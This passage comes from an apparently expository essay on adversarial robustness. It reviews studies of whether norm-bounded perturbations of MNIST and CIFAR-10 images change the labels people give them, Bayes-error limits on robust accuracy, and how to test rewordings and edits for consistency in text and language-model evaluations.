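| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the radius, so no perturbed image lies within the radius of two originals with different labels. The SVHN figures exclude three faulty training images, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. Excluding them is reasonable if the faults are clerical errors, but we would also expect the same image to receive two labels if its label were ambiguous.

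The smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows, so these figures are upper bounds on the true distances between classes. Close pairs are rare, however. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 0.062 of a training image from another class, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would. This bound covers only distances to images in the training set. Yang and colleagues argue that any closer images are too rare to matter for accuracy on these test sets.

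A bigger problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is that the measurements compare unaltered images with each other, but the images an attack produces lie between them. For example, researchers have also trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3. Twice that is 0.6, which is below the smallest distance of 0.737, so the classes pass the test. Yet people read some of the images inside these balls as different digits.

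The ℓ∞ distance allows this because it measures only the largest change to any one pixel. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so two different digits almost always differ by most of the intensity range in at least one pixel. But people can see a stroke from a smaller difference in intensity. If we fade part of an 8 by 0.3 and leave the rest dark, it may start to look like a 3.

### Changing the digit without changing the prediction

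In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) deliberately looked for perturbations that change the label people give an image. Unlike an ordinary attack, theirs leaves the network's prediction the same. They called the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples.

Their algorithm doesn't need access to a network. Given an MNIST test image, it applies small rotations, shifts and similar transformations to training images of other digits and picks the result closest to the test image. It then changes the test image to look more like that result, within the allowed radius.

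A year later, the same five researchers extended this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They showed the altered digits to 40 people, each of whom labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

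| Perturbation | Made by | Share of digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | Hand | 88% |
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount | Algorithm | 55% |

Ambiguity in the original digits can't explain these results. All the labelers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

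The figures are lower bounds on how many balls contain an inconsistent perturbation. A cleverer search may succeed where this one failed, as the gap between 37% and 88% shows. The 70% rule also hides some changes. A digit that half the people read as a 3 and half as a 5 doesn't count as changed, although its label distribution clearly has. (For the attack that changes a limited number of pixels, the paper reports 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107 out of 100, so at least one of the counts is wrong.)

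Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no perturbation within a radius of 0.4 could make its answer differ from the original label. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered at this radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but for many of these digits it guarantees that the network gives an answer people consider wrong. Such an answer is robust under the corrupted-instance definition but an error under the error-region definition.

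Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on digits whose label had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's labels on 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained at that radius matched none. The sets of digits are small, but across a series of networks trained at different radii, networks also matched people's labels less often as the training radius grew. Even training at radii below 0.1 reduced agreement.

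Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. The network is very robust because rounding removes nearly all small changes. But if the extra strokes of a 4 are light enough, rounding can make it identical to a 1, even though people clearly read it as a 4.

Standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST consists of centered, upright, nearly black-and-white digits, none of which resembles the altered ones. A network can have low standard and robust error even if its perturbation sets contain inconsistent perturbations, by relying on features such as the number of bright pixels. That number helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and changes little under perturbations of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

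Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits that they first rotated and shifted slightly and then attacked. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than the ordinary network.

### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

In 2020, MNIST was the only image dataset on which networks could resist perturbations this large. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues could only cite signs of the same problem, such as earlier work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual radius, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

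By 2024, CIFAR-10 networks were robust enough for a direct test at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own network, which tops the RobustBench table for this radius. It classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labeled the remaining 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labeled the unaltered versions.

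The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labelers gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images didn't clearly show any object.

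Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.5%. The researchers predict that networks will stop improving near this level, however large the networks and however good their training data. They attribute the human error of about 10% to attacked images that no longer fit their labels.

The attack probably caused only part of that error. An overall accuracy of 90.5% implies that people labeled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. This was about 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions, which was therefore about 85% if the difference is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. So they would have mislabeled 300 to 400 of these images without the attack, which accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 percentage points of error.

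The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. That figure may overstate how often the attack changed the label, because some of the originals were already hard to recognize. It may also understate how many balls contain an inconsistent perturbation, because AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not people, and no one relabeled the other 7,371 images. The study had only three human labelers, all from the research team. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain if no perturbation in these balls changes the label.

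Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. But removing an image overstates the network's robust accuracy. Even if AutoAttack found an invalid perturbation of the image, a valid one may also fool the network, and the consistent robust error would count that as an error. The network may even have misclassified the image before the attack.

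The network failed on 1,902 images that still passed as examples of their original class. If we accept the rule for validity, the network's consistent robust error is therefore at least 19.0%, compared with a measured robust error of 26.3%. Inconsistent perturbations explain at most about a quarter of the failures, and the rest are real mistakes.

### Why attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people

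Most well-known adversarial examples come from attacks on ordinary networks and still look like their original class. For example, the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon still looks like a panda. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such images only fooled people who had little time to look, while images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily.

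Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, provide measurements that may explain the difference. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation in one is uncorrelated with variation in the others, their measure is

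(sum of λⱼ)² / (sum of λⱼ²)

This equals 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other. It is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class, and about 250 for the most robust networks.

An ordinary network thus confidently classifies a vast variety of images as cats, though nearly all of them look like noise to people. One of these images is probably close to any photograph an attack starts from, so the attack doesn't have to add anything that resembles a cat. The most robust networks are more selective, and some of the images generated from them do look like horses, dogs or deer. An attack on such a network may have to add visible features of another animal, which would explain why some attacked photographs misled both the network and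 the people.

This account is plausible, but Salvatore and colleagues didn't ask anyone to label images. They used photographs as a stand-in for what people recognize, but people also recognize drawings and badly distorted pictures, so the human figure is probably well above 10. The measure also depends on the search. Each search starts from different random noise, so if the network becomes confident after only small adjustments, the final images will vary in almost every direction.

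Salvatore and colleagues still write that perturbations which fool networks don't fool humans. The relabeling by Bartoldson and colleagues contradicts this, and their network is among the 18 that Salvatore and colleagues tested.

### From the most likely label to the whole distribution

The relabeling studies check whether most people still give the same label after the perturbation. To check consistency as Raghunathan and colleagues define it, we need to know how often people give each label before and after.

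Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) published the counts before perturbation for CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives a distribution of human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. People mostly agree with the original labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computes an uncertainty score for each image from these data, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. However, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, note that people may give uncertain labels to more than a third of the images. The two figures are compatible if many images have only a few dissenting labels.

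CIFAR-10H doesn't include attacked images, so it can't show how much a perturbation changes the distribution. Dong and colleagues approach the question with theory. They consider an attack that knows the true label probabilities and moves each training image in the direction that lowers the probability of its label fastest. If adversarial training then keeps the old labels, the share of wrong labels is at least

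(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M

minus an allowance for sampling. Here ε is the radius and q is the average probability of the assigned labels. L limits how fast the label probability can change, and σₘ and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature within the ball. For small radii, the bound grows roughly in proportion to both the radius and the ambiguity of the labels. If everyone agrees on every label, then q = 1 and the bound says nothing.

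In experiments on CIFAR-10, test error rose less during adversarial training when the radius was small and when a group of networks classified the training images confidently. Both results fit the formula, although test error can also rise when the labels are correct.

The bound assumes that σₘ is positive, which means the probability of the label must curve upward in every direction around the image. This can't be true at an image where that probability peaks, such as the most typical picture of a cat. The formula therefore shows what the noise might depend on, but not how much noise there is in CIFAR-10.

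### Limits on robust accuracy from the Bayes error

If perturbations change the label distribution, even the best predictor may lose accuracy under attack. Zhang and Sun (2024) try to calculate this loss in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that the predictor gives the right label throughout the ball around the input.

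Zhang and Sun spread each input evenly over its ball, along with its label, which blurs the data distribution. Where balls with different labels overlap, the labels mix and the Bayes error rises. If all perturbations are consistent, blurring only mixes inputs with the same label distribution, so the Bayes error stays the same. Zhang and Sun found that blurring raised the Bayes error on every dataset they examined. They also add an error term for inputs so close to a class boundary that their balls cross it. For CIFAR-10, this gives an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy. The best certified result they list, from 2023, is 62.84%.

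This limit doesn't fit well with the 73.7% robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured for the network Bartoldson and colleagues trained. If no predictor could exceed 67.49% at a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack must have missed successful perturbations for at least 6% of the test images. That is possible, but the formula can also exaggerate the unavoidable error.

In the earlier example with two equally common inputs, 0 and 1, and a radius of 0.4, a predictor that switches at 0.5 has a robust error of zero. After blurring, the inputs fill the intervals from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4. Zhang and Sun's formula counts a blurred input as an error if a blurred input with the other label lies within 0.4 of it. This applies to inputs between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, which make up a quarter of the blurred distribution. The formula gives an unavoidable error of 25% when the true value is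 zero, because it in effect lets the adversary move each input twice.

Researchers also have to estimate the Bayes error, because they don't know the real distribution. They approximate it from training data or calculate upper and lower bounds. This method gives 67% as the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the human study gives about 90%, so we don't have a reliable figure.

Zhang and Sun also consider a weaker requirement, which lets a predictor change its answer on a small share κ of each ball. They prove that the limit on accuracy rises as κ grows. The weaker requirement suits random perturbations better than adversarial ones, because an adversary would look for the points where the answer changes.

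### Rewordings and edits in text

Raghunathan and colleagues also list replacing words with synonyms as a consistent perturbation. Readers can see that a word has changed, so the argument from imperceptibility doesn't apply. We have to argue directly that the new sentence has the same label, and using a synonym doesn't guarantee this. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are interchangeable in a hotel's advertisement, but in a review that complains about a film's cheap jokes, changing "cheap" to "inexpensive" makes the sentence nonsensical.

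The risk of changing the label grows with the number of replacements. If each replacement keeps the label with probability 0.98, independently of the others, ten replacements keep it with a probability of only 0.82. An attack also searches for versions that change the classifier's answer, rather than picking one at random. The earlier example, with ten replaceable words, has 59,049 versions, and if only one in a thousand changes the label, about 59 of them have a different label. A good classifier will change its answer on these, so the attack may well select one of them.

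Limiting the number of edits to a text doesn't guarantee that its label stays the same, just as limiting the number of changed pixels doesn't guarantee this for an image. Zhang and Sun give the example of deleting the word "just" from a spam email, which leaves it spam. Deleting the word "not" from "the treatment did not work" is an edit of the same size, but it reverses the meaning.

A test that uses only rewordings with the same answer will miss models that ignore relevant changes. Suppose we ask a language model for the average speed of a train that travels 120 kilometers in 2 hours. The answer is 60 kilometers per hour, and it stays the same if we reorder the sentence or call the train a bus. If we change the time to 3 hours, the answer is 40. Three models might respond as follows:

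| Model | Rewordings, correct answer 60 | Edited question, correct answer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the speed | 60 | 40 |
| Has memorized the answer to the original question | 60 | 60 |
| Works out the speed but is confused by unfamiliar wording | Sometimes wrong | 40 |

The rewordings alone can't distinguish the model that calculates from the one that has memorized the answer, since the memorizing model has a robust error of zero on this question. The edited question exposes the memorizing model, but not the one that struggles with unfamiliar wording, so we need both kinds of change. Similarly, ordinary and invariance-based attacks find different faults in image classifiers.

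The edited question isn't a consistent perturbation, so it doesn't belong in T(x). If we scored it against the original answer of 60, the memorizing model would pass and the calculating model would fail. The edited question needs its own answer and should count as a new test question.

People can write such edits on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues note that in 2019 Kaushik and colleagues asked human labelers to change the meaning of documents while altering the text as little as possible. This is the text equivalent of altering digits by hand, which was the most effective method at a radius of 0.4.

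### How to check a test for consistency

The most direct check is to have several people label perturbed inputs. These should be the inputs the attack selected, not random perturbations from the same sets, because an attack can find the rare ones that change the label. The labelers shouldn't know the original labels or which inputs are perturbed. Tramèr and colleagues mixed perturbed and unperturbed digits in equal numbers, which also shows how often people disagree about unperturbed inputs.

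For 0-1 loss, we only need to check whether the most likely label has changed, and a majority vote is enough for that. But for log loss we have to compare how often people give each label, which takes many more people. If the share who give the original label falls from 95% to 55%, about 18 people per version of the input are enough to detect the change four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. If it falls only to 85%, we need about 140.

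With few labelers, chance alone makes distributions look different. Suppose 70% of people would call both the original and the perturbed image a cat. If ten people label each version, the shares who say "cat" will still differ by about 16 percentage points on average. We can correct for this by asking a second group to label the original too. The perturbation has changed the distribution only if the labels of the original and perturbed images differ by more than the two groups' labels of the original do. Averaging over many images makes small changes easier to detect, but we can't tell from the average which images changed.

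Testers should choose the rule for invalid cases before they see the labels, and report the share of invalid cases with its uncertainty. If people judge 14 of 200 attacked inputs to be invalid, the share is 7%, but the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. It also helps to report the number of failures on valid inputs, which gives a lower bound on the consistent robust error. When an attacked input is invalid, testers should search again for a valid perturbation before dropping the input from the test.

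The same check works for questions put to a language model, but people should confirm both that the rewordings kept the answer and that the edits meant to change it did so. If such an edit leaves the answer the same, a model that memorized the answer will appear to have understood the question.
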